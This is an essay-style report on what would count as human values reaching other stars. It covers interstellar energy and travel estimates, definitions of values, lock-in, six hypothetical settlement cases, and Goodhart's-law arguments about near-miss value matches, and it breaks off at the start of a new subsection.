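# What it would mean for human values to reach other stars

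## The question and its background

Interstellar settlement means building a lasting colony, or at least a self-sustaining industrial base, around another star. Nobody has tried it. Many who write about it expect machines to arrive first, and some expect that no living human will ever make the trip.

If they are right, it is unclear what would count as human values reaching another star. Software minds there might keep every rule their builders wrote down. They might also have reasoned their way to conclusions that would have horrified those builders, or have forgotten that builders existed. People disagree about which of these would be a failure, and they may need to settle the disagreement before launch. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, explains why. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend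 than to attack, whoever settles them first could hold them indefinitely, and the values on board the early ships might still prevail there a very long time later. The essay treats this as one route to lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely.

### Distance, speed and energy

The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.2 light-years away, and the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across. A light-year is the distance light travels in a year. Gohd (2026) reported in *1 light-day from Earth!* that the Voyager 1 probe, which NASA launched in 1977, had just reached a distance of one light-day. At 38,000 miles an hour, the speed given in Inquisitr's *Voyager 1 becomes first spacecraft to reach one light-day from Earth* (2026), it would take roughly 74,000 years to travel the distance to Proxima.

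So a serious plan needs a sizable fraction of the speed of light. At 10% of light speed, the trip to Proxima takes 42 years and crossing the whole galaxy takes a million. At 90%, the trips take a little under five years and about 111,000 years. These times are measured by clocks on Earth. At 90%, a clock on board runs slow by a factor of 2.3, so a crew would age about two years on the way to Proxima. Even by radio, sending a question to settlers there and getting a reply would take at least 8.4 years.

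Travelling faster takes more energy. A mass *m* moving at speed *v* has kinetic energy (γ − 1)*mc*², where *c* is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). One kilogram has about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules at 10% of light speed and about 260 times as much at 90%. The energy is proportional to the mass, which is the main reason small payloads look attractive. (In this report, a payload is whatever people send to another star to act or be used there.) A ship that stops by rocket needs still more energy, because it has to carry its braking fuel from the start.

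In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated what it would take to carry out an extreme case: sending a self-copying machine, or replicator, to every galaxy that a probe could still reach in an expanding universe. Each replicator weighs 30 grams, including its AI. It lands on an asteroid or a planet, builds industry from local material and launches more probes. To power this, a future civilisation takes Mercury apart and turns it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, which they estimate would take about 31 years of automated mining. They assume that the collectors turn a third of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts into usable power and that half of that goes into the probes' motion, which leaves about 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts.

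A 30-gram replicator that brakes from half the speed of light with a nuclear fission rocket needs a launch mass of about 35 tonnes, nearly all of it fuel. Launching two such probes to each of 116 million galaxies takes 1.13 × 10²⁹ joules, which the available power would supply in about half an hour. Armstrong and Sandberg did the same calculation for other rockets and for a 500-tonne replicator, an upper limit they took from a conservative 1980 design.

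| Braking method | Launch speed | Solar output needed, 30-gram replicator | Solar output needed, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% of light speed | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 2 hours 20 minutes | 4,390 years |
| No rocket (cosmic expansion slows the probe) | 99% | 24 minutes | 754 years |

Forethought gives a similar estimate: "minutes or hours" of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the other galaxies. This depends heavily on speed. The Milky Way has around 250 billion stars, far more than the number of reachable galaxies, and sending the 35-tonne fission design to each of them at half light speed would take about three weeks of solar output on Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions. The reason given for expecting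 the galaxy to need no more solar output than the universe is that much lower speeds are enough for the shorter distances. That seems fair, since at a tenth of light speed Armstrong and Sandberg's rocket equation gives a launch mass only a dozen or so times that of the replicator, compared with about a million times at half light speed.

None of this hardware exists, and Armstrong and Sandberg asked what known physics allows, which is a much easier question than what anyone will build. But the margins are very large, and even if they are wrong by a factor of a thousand, the fission launch takes three weeks.

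### Why the travellers would probably be machines

Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a ship carrying human couples, life support, a database and a factory would also count as a replicator, since its crew could reproduce and its factory could build more ships. It would weigh thousands of tons, and they expect it would have many social problems.

Data weighs almost nothing, so fitting human culture on board is not the problem. By one estimate, a single gram of diamond, with two kinds of carbon atom serving as ones and zeros, could hold roughly all the data in the world in the early 2010s plus a map of the brain connections of everyone in Britain.

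The comparison has not always looked so one-sided. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, put the mass needed to carry one human between stars at about 100 tonnes. Their AI probe of the 2050s, with computing power to match a human brain, was heavier, at 260 tonnes. The computer accounted for only 40 tonnes, and solar cells and radiators for waste heat made up most of the rest. They expected the two masses to become equal at some point between 2050 and 2060, and thought a payload of about a kilogram was imaginable by 2090 if computers kept improving. These figures extrapolate hardware trends from before 2018 and assume that a human-level AI uses as much power as a simulated brain, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Their point that an AI could stay switched off between the stars, while a crew would need food for the whole journey, does not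 depend on the forecast.

Feeding a crew is a large part of the difficulty of sending humans to other stars. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025), an essay on a site about interstellar flight, names propulsion and closed-loop life support (recycling all air, water and food) as the two obstacles to human crews. It cites an estimate that a person in an industrialised country draws on 3 to 10 hectares of land. The essay says the first starfarers will probably be machine "descendants", though humans might follow once machines have prepared the way. Torres, a severe critic of the whole enterprise, also sees an engineering obstacle. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023) argues that a civilisation spread between the stars would almost certainly have to be digital, because space is too hostile for bodies like ours.

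Hein and Baxter mention an in-between case, proposals for machines that would carry embryos, or just cells, and raise human children at the destination. No living human would make the journey, but humans would end up living there. It is much less obvious that children raised by machines would have human values than that they would have human bodies.

### What a value is

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses "values" to mean systematic preferences, the criteria that lead someone to judge certain options better than others and choose accordingly. This is broader than the everyday sense, which is often limited to moral rules. A few values are absolute and require or forbid something whatever the alternatives, such as the rule that parents must care for their children. Most are relative and conflict with each other, as when the more sustainable of two products is the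 less safe one. Most are also implicit, so people act on them without knowing it and could not list them if asked. Heylighen's example is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and did not think to mention that he also wanted to eat. Anyone who draws up a list of values for a starship is likewise liable to leave out values they hold without knowing it.

Defining human values by what people choose misses something, since people often choose things they think are bad and fail to choose things they care about. A safer definition is that human values are what people care about and judge good. That still leaves three versions, which we can illustrate with a grandmother who insists that her grandchildren marry within the faith.

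Her actual values are what she cares about now, including the marriage rule, even where they contradict each other. Her considered values are the ones she stands by after thinking it over with the information she has. If a granddaughter presses her, she may decide that she always wanted a family that still gathers on feast days, and give up the rule. Her idealised values are the ones she would hold after better information and reflection, perhaps far more of both than anyone manages in a lifetime.

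Watching and questioning a person will reveal a good part of her actual values, and time and argument will bring out her considered ones. Idealised values are harder to discover because nobody can observe them. They are the values she would hold under hypothetical conditions, and they may well depend on which facts she learns, in what order, and who argues with her. The distinction matters for a starship because a payload that faithfully preserved its senders' actual values would also preserve prejudices they might have dropped ten years after launch.

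### Four answers

Emigration raises the same question on a small scale. Suppose a devout family leaves its village for another continent, and eighty years later a cousin from the village visits the great-grandchildren. Did the family's values survive the move? Starting from the actual values the emigrants left with, the cousin could be asking any of four things:

- Whether the same value content survives, so that the great-grandchildren care about the same particular things in the same order of importance, keep the fasts and put family before money.
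- Whether a human-style process of reflection survives, so that they still revise their values by argument, experience and the search for consistency, even if this has led them to give up the fasts.
- Whether the line of cultural descent is unbroken, with each generation having learned from the one before, all the way back to the village, whatever they now believe.
- Whether the emigrants would endorse the people now living there, which is to say that the great-grandmother would approve if someone told her how they turned out.

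If everything has gone well, the cousin gets a yes to all four questions and never notices that they are separate. But the answers can easily differ. A great-grandson who left the church after years of arguing with the priest over scripture has given up much of what his great-grandmother believed, though he went about it much as she might have, and with her books. The family next door, who come from another country, may happen to keep identical fasts with no link to the village. Religions have fought over these distinctions. When the Protestants broke with Rome, they quarreled partly over whether being faithful meant keeping an unbroken succession of bishops or following the text.

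The comparison flatters the starship in one respect. Emigrants are human, and they bring hunger, fear of death and love of their children with them without having to pack any of it. Heylighen traces values back to exactly this, the need of a living thing to keep itself going. Software does not get these by default. He does think that today's language models absorb many human values from the text they learn from, with nobody writing out a list, so something could travel that way. But he also thinks that such models have no goals of their own, and it is debatable whether a mind like that would hold the values or only carry them. (What "reach" has to include, arrival alone or some lasting influence after it, is a further question.)

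### "Humanity survives" has the same problem

Finneron-Burns shows in *'Humanity'* that asking whether humanity survives is no simpler than asking whether its values do. The dictionary meaning of the word is all living human beings. But she imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason. The species survives without complex language, art or science, and many people would say that humanity had ended. She also discusses a case from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each human generation starts from scratch, with no knowledge that the last one existed. Frick concludes that much of what we mean by humanity is lost there too.

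Cases like these push people towards defining humanity by what humans can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Toby Ord, who writes on existential risk, would extend the word to any new kinds of moral agent that humans give rise to. On either definition, humanity could continue with no humans in it. Finneron-Burns thinks humanity requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing, so for her a civilisation of uploaded minds or AI would mean that humanity had ended, even if it could do everything humans do. To explain why bodies matter, she borrows Bernard Williams's thought that it may make no difference to the universe who does the science and writes the music, but it makes a difference to us. This explains the attachment well enough, but it will not persuade someone who does not share it.

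Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of extinction, has names for three outcomes that get mixed up here. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out for good. Final extinction happens if our species dies out and also leaves no successors. A successor is any mind or civilisation that takes over from humans, whether or not it resembles them. Normative extinction happens if there are successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

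Torres's examples show how the three kinds of extinction differ. If genetically engineered "posthumans" take over and the last ordinary humans then die out, that is terminal extinction without final extinction. If an AI kills everyone and spends the rest of time making paperclips, that is also terminal but not final extinction, because the AI is a successor. By almost anyone's standards, it is a normative extinction too.

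Two people can both oppose human extinction and want opposite futures. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, describes one person who wants to preserve our species and another who is indifferent to its survival, or would even like to see something better replace it. If machine minds thrived across the galaxy and nobody was left on Earth, the first person would consider it a catastrophe, while the second might consider it the best thing that ever happened. Torres regards the second view as a kind of support for extinction, which its holders would dispute.

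Machines could also settle the galaxy while humans live on comfortably at home. There would be no extinction of Torres's terminal or final kind, but someone would still have to judge whether human values had gone with the machines. The idea of normative extinction comes closest to that judgement. To avoid it, successors must have whatever they ought to have, but each person has to decide what that is. Four possible answers are the same values as humans, a human way of reflecting, descent from human culture, and human approval.

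## What a usable test must specify, and six cases to try it on

Each of the four answers only outlines a test. Before anyone could apply one to a real star system, they would have to specify five things: whose values count, what must hold them, how much control the holder must have over the star system, for how long, and how closely the holder's values must match the original ones.

Suppose Iceland sends a million software minds to Proxima, and an inspector checks on them 500 years after they land. The inspector tests for the values that most Icelanders held in the launch year. Most of the minds at Proxima must still hold those values, though they need not control anything. The match is close enough if the minds would agree with those Icelanders on nine in ten questions of a long survey.

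The settlers pass comfortably if the control blank is filled in with "none". But 300 years earlier, a mining program that optimizes only for tonnage took over all the machines that collect the star's energy. It left the settlers enough power to keep running and has ignored them since. If the inspector changes the blank to "enough to decide how most of the star's energy is used", the settlers fail, although nothing at Proxima has changed. Two people could argue about the colony for years without noticing that they had filled in one blank differently.

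### Filling in the blanks

The values could belong to one person, to a culture or to everyone. One person's values are human values, even if that person is a dictator. Forethought imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. If those copies boarded a starship, one human's values would reach another star. Counting only the values all humans share is safer, but it leaves out anything people disagree about. Care for children would probably be included, while religion and the moral standing of animals would not. The test must also specify whether it means actual, considered or idealised values. In this section, "values" means the actual values people have at launch, unless stated otherwise.

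A text, a mind or an institution could hold the values. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an analysis of how AI could make values last, points out that a text preserves little. Nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas that new technology has created. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was a copy of a human brain or an AI that had spent years learning what its founders meant. An institution could hold the values more firmly than any of its members. Each of its AI members might drift a little, while majority votes, or a fresh copy of the original AI, kept its decisions true to the original values. An inspector who interviewed one settler could therefore easily misjudge the institution's values.

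Control can be partial. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI that always remains more powerful than the colony. It would stop the settlers from seizing other people's star systems, doing anything that could destroy the universe, or causing suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise they could govern themselves as they liked. If the settlers came to despise everything Earth stood for, the senders' values would still rule out the worst outcomes but nothing else, which would be enough for some senders.

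As for how long lock-in could last, Forethought is most confident about millions of years, for a civilisation that stays on Earth and is willing to stagnate. It thinks it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless aliens interfere. A much shorter period can still matter if people use it to secure a longer one. Forethought describes a government that makes itself safe for 10 years, uses those years to secure another 20, then another 40, doubling each time. Seventeen stages would last more than a million years. But if each stage has a 95% chance of success, all seventeen succeed only about 42% of the time, so the stages would have to become more reliable as well as longer.

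Finally, the test must specify how close the match must be. Forethought suggests that the American founders' liberal values have lasted 250 years in "modified but recognisable form". But the founders' constitution also protected slavery, and women could not vote in most of the country. The founders' values are still in force by a loose standard, but by a strict one they lost power long ago, and most Americans are glad they did.

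### Three senses of "reach"

In the weakest sense, values reach a star when information about them arrives. Radio sermons and election speeches from the 1930s had passed Proxima before 1945, though very faintly, so human values have already reached it in this sense.

In another sense, values reach a star when a mind there holds them, which means caring about them and judging by them, not just knowing about them. A historian can know a lot about Aztec religion without believing any of it. The Icelandic settlers hold their values in this sense, even though the mining program has left them powerless.

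Values can also reach a star by shaping what happens there. Usually a mind that holds the values would do the shaping, but a machine with no opinions could enforce a ban on slavery for a million years, as long as it could recognise slavery and stop it.

Which sense to use depends on why someone cares. Someone who mainly wants less suffering needs the values to shape events, while someone who wants a human outlook to survive somewhere might settle for minds that hold it, even if those minds control nothing.

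### Why the first arrivals might keep what they take

Shaping events for a century would matter much less if the next ship to arrive could undo the result. The main reason to think it couldn't is defence-dominance, the term in international relations for when defending territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. On Earth this has always been temporary. Castles favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. Forethought argues that defence-dominance could become permanent once there is no important technology left to invent. Owners might still sell some star systems or give them away, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the first one, so it would matter a great deal whether the first owners were the fastest to arrive, the highest bidders at an auction, or the winners under some agreed scheme.

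Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has set out the physical case in a talk on war between galaxies. He imagines two neighbouring galaxies, 2.5 million light-years apart, each with a civilisation that uses the energy of all its stars and has the best technology that physics allows. A laser attack would come without warning and could blow up an Earth-sized planet in about a millisecond, going by the talk's figures of 10³⁵ watts against 10³² joules (Wiblin says microseconds). But the attackers would be aiming by light 2.5 million years old, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it would miss anything that moved unpredictably.

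Projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but they travel slower than light, so the defenders may see them coming. Nudging a projectile off course also takes far fewer resources than launching it. An invasion fleet would have to brake, which would make it visible for thousands of years, and then fight without resupply against defenders supplied by a whole galaxy's industry.

Most of this advantage comes from distance, and stars are much closer together than galaxies. If defenders see a projectile at launch, their warning time is *d*/*v* − *d*/*c*, where *d* is the distance and *v* the projectile's speed. At 90% of light speed, this gives about 280,000 years between the two galaxies and less than six months between Proxima and the Sun. The age of the information a laser crew would aim by falls from 5 million years to 8.4 years. Defending a star system could still take fewer resources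 than capturing it, but the argument about galaxies doesn't show that, and Forethought's conclusion about star systems is conditional.

*MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper on deterrence between civilisations around different stars, argues that any interstellar attack is a gamble. The delay between detecting a target and reaching it is a serious problem for the attacker, and other civilisations, perhaps more advanced ones, may not want a neighbour that commits genocide. This argument relies on fear of the consequences, so it wouldn't deter an attacker that doesn't care what happens to it afterwards. The paper also leaves open how likely retaliation would have to be to deter an attacker.

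The argument also depends on the defenders being ready. The safe civilisation in Wiblin's talk has spread over billions of habitats on random orbits, giving up some efficiency to do so. A 30-gram replicator that has just landed on an asteroid has not had time to do this. The first arrivals would be easy to dislodge for some time after landing, and a ship with better engines might even arrive before one that left Earth earlier.

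Some dangers could get past any local defence. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, lists self-replicating machines, strange matter (a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact) and vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered space would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it met. Stone argues that with enough independent civilisations, one will almost inevitably cause such a catastrophe unless very effective governance covers them all. If each of the galaxy's 250 billion star systems has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing one, the chance that at least one does is 22%. At one in a hundred billion, it is 92%. The argument depends on whether physics allows such a catastrophe. The nightwatchman essay cites an estimate of about 25% that someone with the best possible technology could trigger vacuum decay deliberately.

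Even a perfect defence against outsiders would not stop a star system's values from changing from within. Forethought expects star systems at peace to diverge slowly from their founding civilisations through ordinary cultural change. Some of that change would be value drift, meaning change that the earlier holders of the values would not accept as learning or correction. For the first arrivals' values to last, something inside the star system would also have to keep them steady.

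### Lock-in

This is where the exact definition of lock-in matters. According to Forethought, a feature of the long-run future locks in at a particular time if two conditions hold:

- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After that time, far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability.

Global value lock-in is the special case where the locked-in feature is the values of those in power. Before lock-in, actors with many different values might end up in power. Afterwards, all powerful actors have values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it.

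Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines lock-in differently, as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. This definition needs to specify who would find them impossible to change. If AI settlers could rewrite their laws at any time but their builders made them never want to, only their own preferences stop them. A definition in terms of probability counts this as lock-in, which seems right. Forethought admits that the definition doesn't distinguish between a leader who rashly fixes a personal best guess and a society that has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it would still listen.

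Lock-in can preserve values that nobody sent, because a star system could lock in a mistake made in its first year. It also allows for change, since settlers could lock in a procedure for revising their values and then revise them forever.

### What makes a test worth using

A good test has to meet three standards. Some payloads should pass it and some should fail. Evidence should be able to bear on the result, even if no evidence could ever settle it. And passing should track some reason people have for caring whether human values arrive.

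A test is trivial if almost any payload sent by humans would pass it. One example is "The payload shows some trace of what humans cared about." An empty fuel tank would pass this test, because its design shows that someone cared about preventing leaks.

An impossible test is one that no payload would pass, and neither would the next human generation. An example is requiring settlers to rank everything exactly as the senders did. An easy check before launch is to apply the test to the senders' own grandchildren. If they fail, either the test is too strict or the senders object to differences within their own family that starships did not cause.

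A test can avoid both faults and still be useless. Suppose the settlers pass if they speak a language descended from a human one. Some payloads would pass and others wouldn't, and a linguist could probably tell which from a few hours of recordings. But settlers who tortured each other could still pass, so the result would reassure few people who worry about human values.

The opposite problem arises if settlers pass the test by having the values humanity would reach after unlimited reflection. Many people would care a great deal about the result. But unless someone has at least a rough idea of what those values are, no fact about the settlers would be evidence that they had passed or failed.

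### The six cases

These six cases are fixed, so that the four tests can be compared on the same ground.

| Case | What is at the star | What it values | Link to Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library | An archive of human culture with no reader | Nothing | Humans sent it |
| The fixed charter | AI settlers | What a value statement written on Earth lays down, which they never revise | Humans built the settlers and wrote the statement |
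| The revisers | AI settlers | Conclusions that most people today would reject, after 10,000 years of reflection | Humans built them, and they started from human ethics |
| The orphans | Humans whom machines raised from embryos | Whatever they came to value without human culture | Human biological parents and human-built machines |
| The maximiser | An AI | Paperclips and nothing else | Humans built it |
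| The strangers | Aliens | The same things as we do | None |

In every case but the library, those at the star have full control of the system and are likely to keep it. This holds two of the blanks constant, so if the verdict changes between these cases, the reason can't be a difference in how much control they have or how likely it is to last.

The library is complete and undamaged, but nobody ever comes to open it. It has the novels, the law codes and hours of recorded debate between philosophers. It doesn't include any stored minds that a computer could start up, since a stored mind could later read the library.

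The settlers under the fixed charter learn physics, build things and apply the charter to situations its writers never imagined, but they never change it. Forethought says settlers might manage this by restarting an untouched copy of the original AI to rule on hard questions, and by refusing to consider arguments that might change their minds, even if that meant giving up philosophy. In a letter to James Madison, which Forethought quotes, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living, so no society can make a perpetual constitution, and that every law expires after 19 years. Forethought notes that this argument wouldn't apply to a generation that never died, which the settlers might be, but suspects that over long enough periods we should treat one immortal person as a series of different people.

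The revisers have done something like what Ord and others call the long reflection, in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then takes its time deciding what to do with the universe. But the revisers are AIs, and they did the reflecting without us. They reasoned much as humans do, and nobody tampered with them. They might have concluded, for example, that it is always wrong to create a being that can suffer. The claim that most people today "would reject" such a conclusion is about how they would respond if they heard it now. They might accept it after 10,000 years of argument, or the revisers might be wrong. Forethought also raises the possibility that every institution that takes philosophy seriously would end up behaving in much the same way, wherever it started. If so, the revisers' human starting point might have made little difference to their conclusions.

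The orphans have ordinary human bodies and brains. Machines bring the embryos to term, feed and protect the children, and teach them a purpose-made language and how to run the settlement. The machines pass on no stories, history, religion or moral teaching from Earth. Once the children grow up, they are in charge.

The maximiser may understand human ethics better than any ethicist, but it has no interest in following it. It would probably not attack its neighbours. Wiblin points out that even an AI that wanted only paperclips would get more of them by converting and defending its own galaxy than by invading others.

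The strangers' values match ours exactly, including which take priority when they conflict. They share no ancestor with us and have never received a signal from Earth. Such a match would be a remarkable coincidence, but aliens settling nearby might not be. Forethought guesses that if all life on Earth died out, or intelligence never evolved here again, aliens would have about a 50% chance of eventually settling our part of the universe. This is the only one of the six cases in which nothing has travelled from Earth, so it separates whether our values are at the star from whether they came from us.

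## Testing for the same value content

A content test compares what those at the star care about with what the senders actually cared about when the ship left. It ignores how the settlers came by their values, so aliens with the same values could pass it. Most people probably first take "human values reached another star" in this sense. But no two humans have quite the same values, so whoever applies the test has to decide how big a difference to allow. That depends on whether small differences stay small once the settlers can rebuild a solar system.

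### How fine a match

An exact ranking of outcomes is the most demanding standard. For any two futures, the settlers must prefer whichever one the senders would have preferred, even in choices that nobody on Earth faced. A list of specific goods, such as friendship, music, knowledge and the safety of children, is less demanding. The settlers would have to care about each of these for its own sake, though perhaps in different proportions than the senders did. A comparison on broad dimensions is the least demanding, since the inspector only looks at where the settlers stand on a few large contrasts, such as tradition against novelty.

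The psychologist Shalom Schwartz devised the best-known scheme of broad dimensions, which sorts values into ten types and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring types, such as stimulation and hedonism, tend to go together, while opposite types, such as stimulation and security, conflict. One axis contrasts openness to change with conservation, and the other contrasts concern for others with concern for oneself. *Values, motivation, and physical activity among Chinese sport sciences students* reports that researchers have confirmed the scheme in more than 100 countries. A later version has 19 values. *Values, intercultural sensitivity, and uncertainty management* reports that many societies share the circular structure but prioritise different values.

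Requiring two people to rank their values identically would be a strict test even under these coarse schemes. There are about 3.6 million ways to rank ten values and about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ ways to rank nineteen, or about 15 million rankings for every person alive. People don't rank values at random, so some will share a ranking. But there are vastly more possible outcomes than types of value, and probably no two people have ever agreed on how to rank every outcome.

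### How far apart people already are

A natural yardstick is how much living humans differ in their values. Schwartz's survey asks people to rate 56 or 57 items, such as equality, as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). *Individualism and Egalitarianism Can Kill*, a study of coronavirus deaths that reuses the data, reports 67,145 participants from 68 countries, surveyed between 1988 and 2002. Many were teachers and students who were easy for researchers to reach, so the samples don't represent their countries well. The researchers checked statistically that the items meant roughly the same thing in different cultures, and an inspector would need to do at least that much before giving the questions to an AI.

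Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used a larger set of surveys, covering 406,185 people from 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022. They found that national values had diverged, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Geographic closeness also became a stronger predictor of similar values. These populations shared a planet and, for half of that period, the internet, so it would be odd to demand less divergence from settlers four light-years away.

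To turn human differences into a unit, give everyone the same *k* questions, and let *s*ᵢ be the standard deviation of human answers to question *i*. The distance between two people *x* and *y* is

*d* = √( Σ ((*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)/*s*ᵢ)² ).

The typical distance between the values of two randomly chosen living people can serve as one unit. Settlers whose values are half a unit from a sender's are closer to that sender than a random stranger typically is.

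Measuring the settlers' distance from the average human instead can mislead, because a payload with perfectly average values might hold values that no human holds. If the answers to different questions are independent, two random people are about √(2*k*) apart, while each is only about √*k* from the average. The average payload would therefore be about 0.7 units from a typical person, closer than most other humans are. But if half a country loves tradition and the other half can't stand it, the average is a lukewarm attitude that nobody holds. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020) similarly argue in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* that averages in survey research give a poor picture of how values fit together or conflict among the individuals in a culture. They recommend counting how many people hold each priority.

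Dividing by *s*ᵢ makes a given difference in answers count for more on questions where humans mostly agree. Humans disagree a lot about religion and hardly at all about whether to hurt children for fun, so a difference that would be ordinary on religion could put the settlers dozens of units away on cruelty. But a survey measures the spread only for questions someone thought to ask. Nobody has measured how much humans differ over whether the people of the future should be conscious, and an inspector might badly need that figure.

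### Why a near miss might be worthless

So far, we have assumed that settlers about one unit away from us would build a future we'd like about as much as one built by our neighbours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks small differences can do much more damage. In *Value is Fragile*, he argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail, along with what he calls metamorals, the standards by which people judge and revise their morals.

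He gives three examples of minds that have nearly all human values but lack one of them:

- A mind without boredom finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind that wants the right feelings, but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither.
- A mind that doesn't value conscious experience makes real discoveries, but there is nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible.

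Eliezer Yudkowsky writes, "A single blow and all value shatters," but adds that not every blow would do this. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's expected value. He says we might want to be friends with aliens that had evolved just these three.

Yudkowsky argues that intelligence would not stop a mind from wasting a galaxy on one repeated experience, because the mind would notice the repetition and not care. Most minds with a goal would explore for as long as exploring was useful and then repeat the best thing they had found. Wanting novelty for its own sake is a quirk of human evolution, and a mind without that desire has no standard by which repetition is a mistake.

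The future need not look familiar to pass this test. Yudkowsky says he would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings who trade unimaginable goods and live lives he could never understand. His examples therefore support testing for a list of specific goods, but they don't show that the settlers must rank everything as we do. Elsewhere he makes the stronger claim that if someone started to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI built from it would fall off rapidly. The examples do little to support this, since they all remove a whole dimension of value and a random mutation might not.

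*No Easy Eutopia* reaches a milder version of the same conclusion. It argues that a single flaw could make the future fall far short of what humanity might have achieved, even if we avoid obvious catastrophes and almost everyone gets most of what they want for themselves. The essay admits the strange implication that we should prefer a 60–40 gamble between the best kind of future and extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful.

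### The argument from extreme search

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a formal argument behind these examples in his essay *An even deeper atheism*. The closest he has found is extremal Goodhart, a version of Goodhart's law, which is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the extremal version, as defined in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), a measure tracks a goal well in ordinary conditions, but selecting for very high values of the measure leads to conditions where that relationship no longer holds. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.

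If we treat the settlers' values as an imperfect measure of ours, the argument goes like this:

1. The settlers' values and ours mostly agree about the choices that people ordinarily face.
2. With a star's energy and advanced technology, the settlers search a vastly larger set of options and take whichever one their own values rank highest.
3. That option is unlike anything in the range where the two sets of values agreed, and the agreement breaks down there.
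4. Being best by their values is therefore no evidence of being good by ours, and we should expect the option to be about as good as one picked at random.
5. An arrangement of matter picked at random is worthless to us.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is false in the simplest statistical model. Suppose each option has a score on the settlers' values (the proxy) and a score on ours (the true value). Both scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. The settlers choose the option with the highest proxy score from a million options. On average, that score is about 4.86. The expected true value is 0.9 times the proxy score, so the chosen option scores on average about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean by our values.

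If we had chosen for ourselves, we would have got 4.86, so the mismatch loses us a tenth of the gain. A larger search improves our result, and with a trillion options the settlers' favourite would score about 6.4. Even if the correlation were only 0.5, their favourite of a million would still score 2.4. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of loss regressional Goodhart and say that no imperfect measure can avoid it. In the earlier *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant calls it by far the most benign type. The value would collapse only if the real situation differed from this model.

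#### Rare, very large errors

The error, meaning the gap between the proxy and the true value, might not follow a normal distribution. Suppose the correlation is still 0.9, but 999 in every 1,000 options have no error, and the remaining one has an error drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15.3. The settlers then agree with us perfectly on almost every option. But when they pick the option they rate highest out of a million, it will almost certainly be one of the thousand or so with errors, and it will score only about 0.2 by our values.

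This imitates what statisticians call a heavy tail, where extreme results are much more common than in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results for errors that are independent of the true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail and the true value has a lighter one, the expected true value eventually returns to its overall average as the required proxy score rises, as in step 4. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit instead.

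When errors are heavy-tailed, searching harder can also do harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rough rule for how selective a search can safely be in that case. At a correlation of ρ, choosing a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.9, that fraction is nearly half. Choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, and choosing one in a million requires about 0.9999999999995. By this rule, settlers with a galaxy to search would need values almost identical to ours.

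The outcome can get worse if the error depends on the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption of independence in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When the true value and the error were jointly normal and the true value varied more than the error, searching harder still improved the outcome without limit. But in another example, where the least valuable options tend to have the largest errors in their favour, searching harder drives the true value to its minimum. In one version, requiring a proxy score above 30 cuts the expected true value from 1 to about 0.001.

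#### Searching beyond familiar cases

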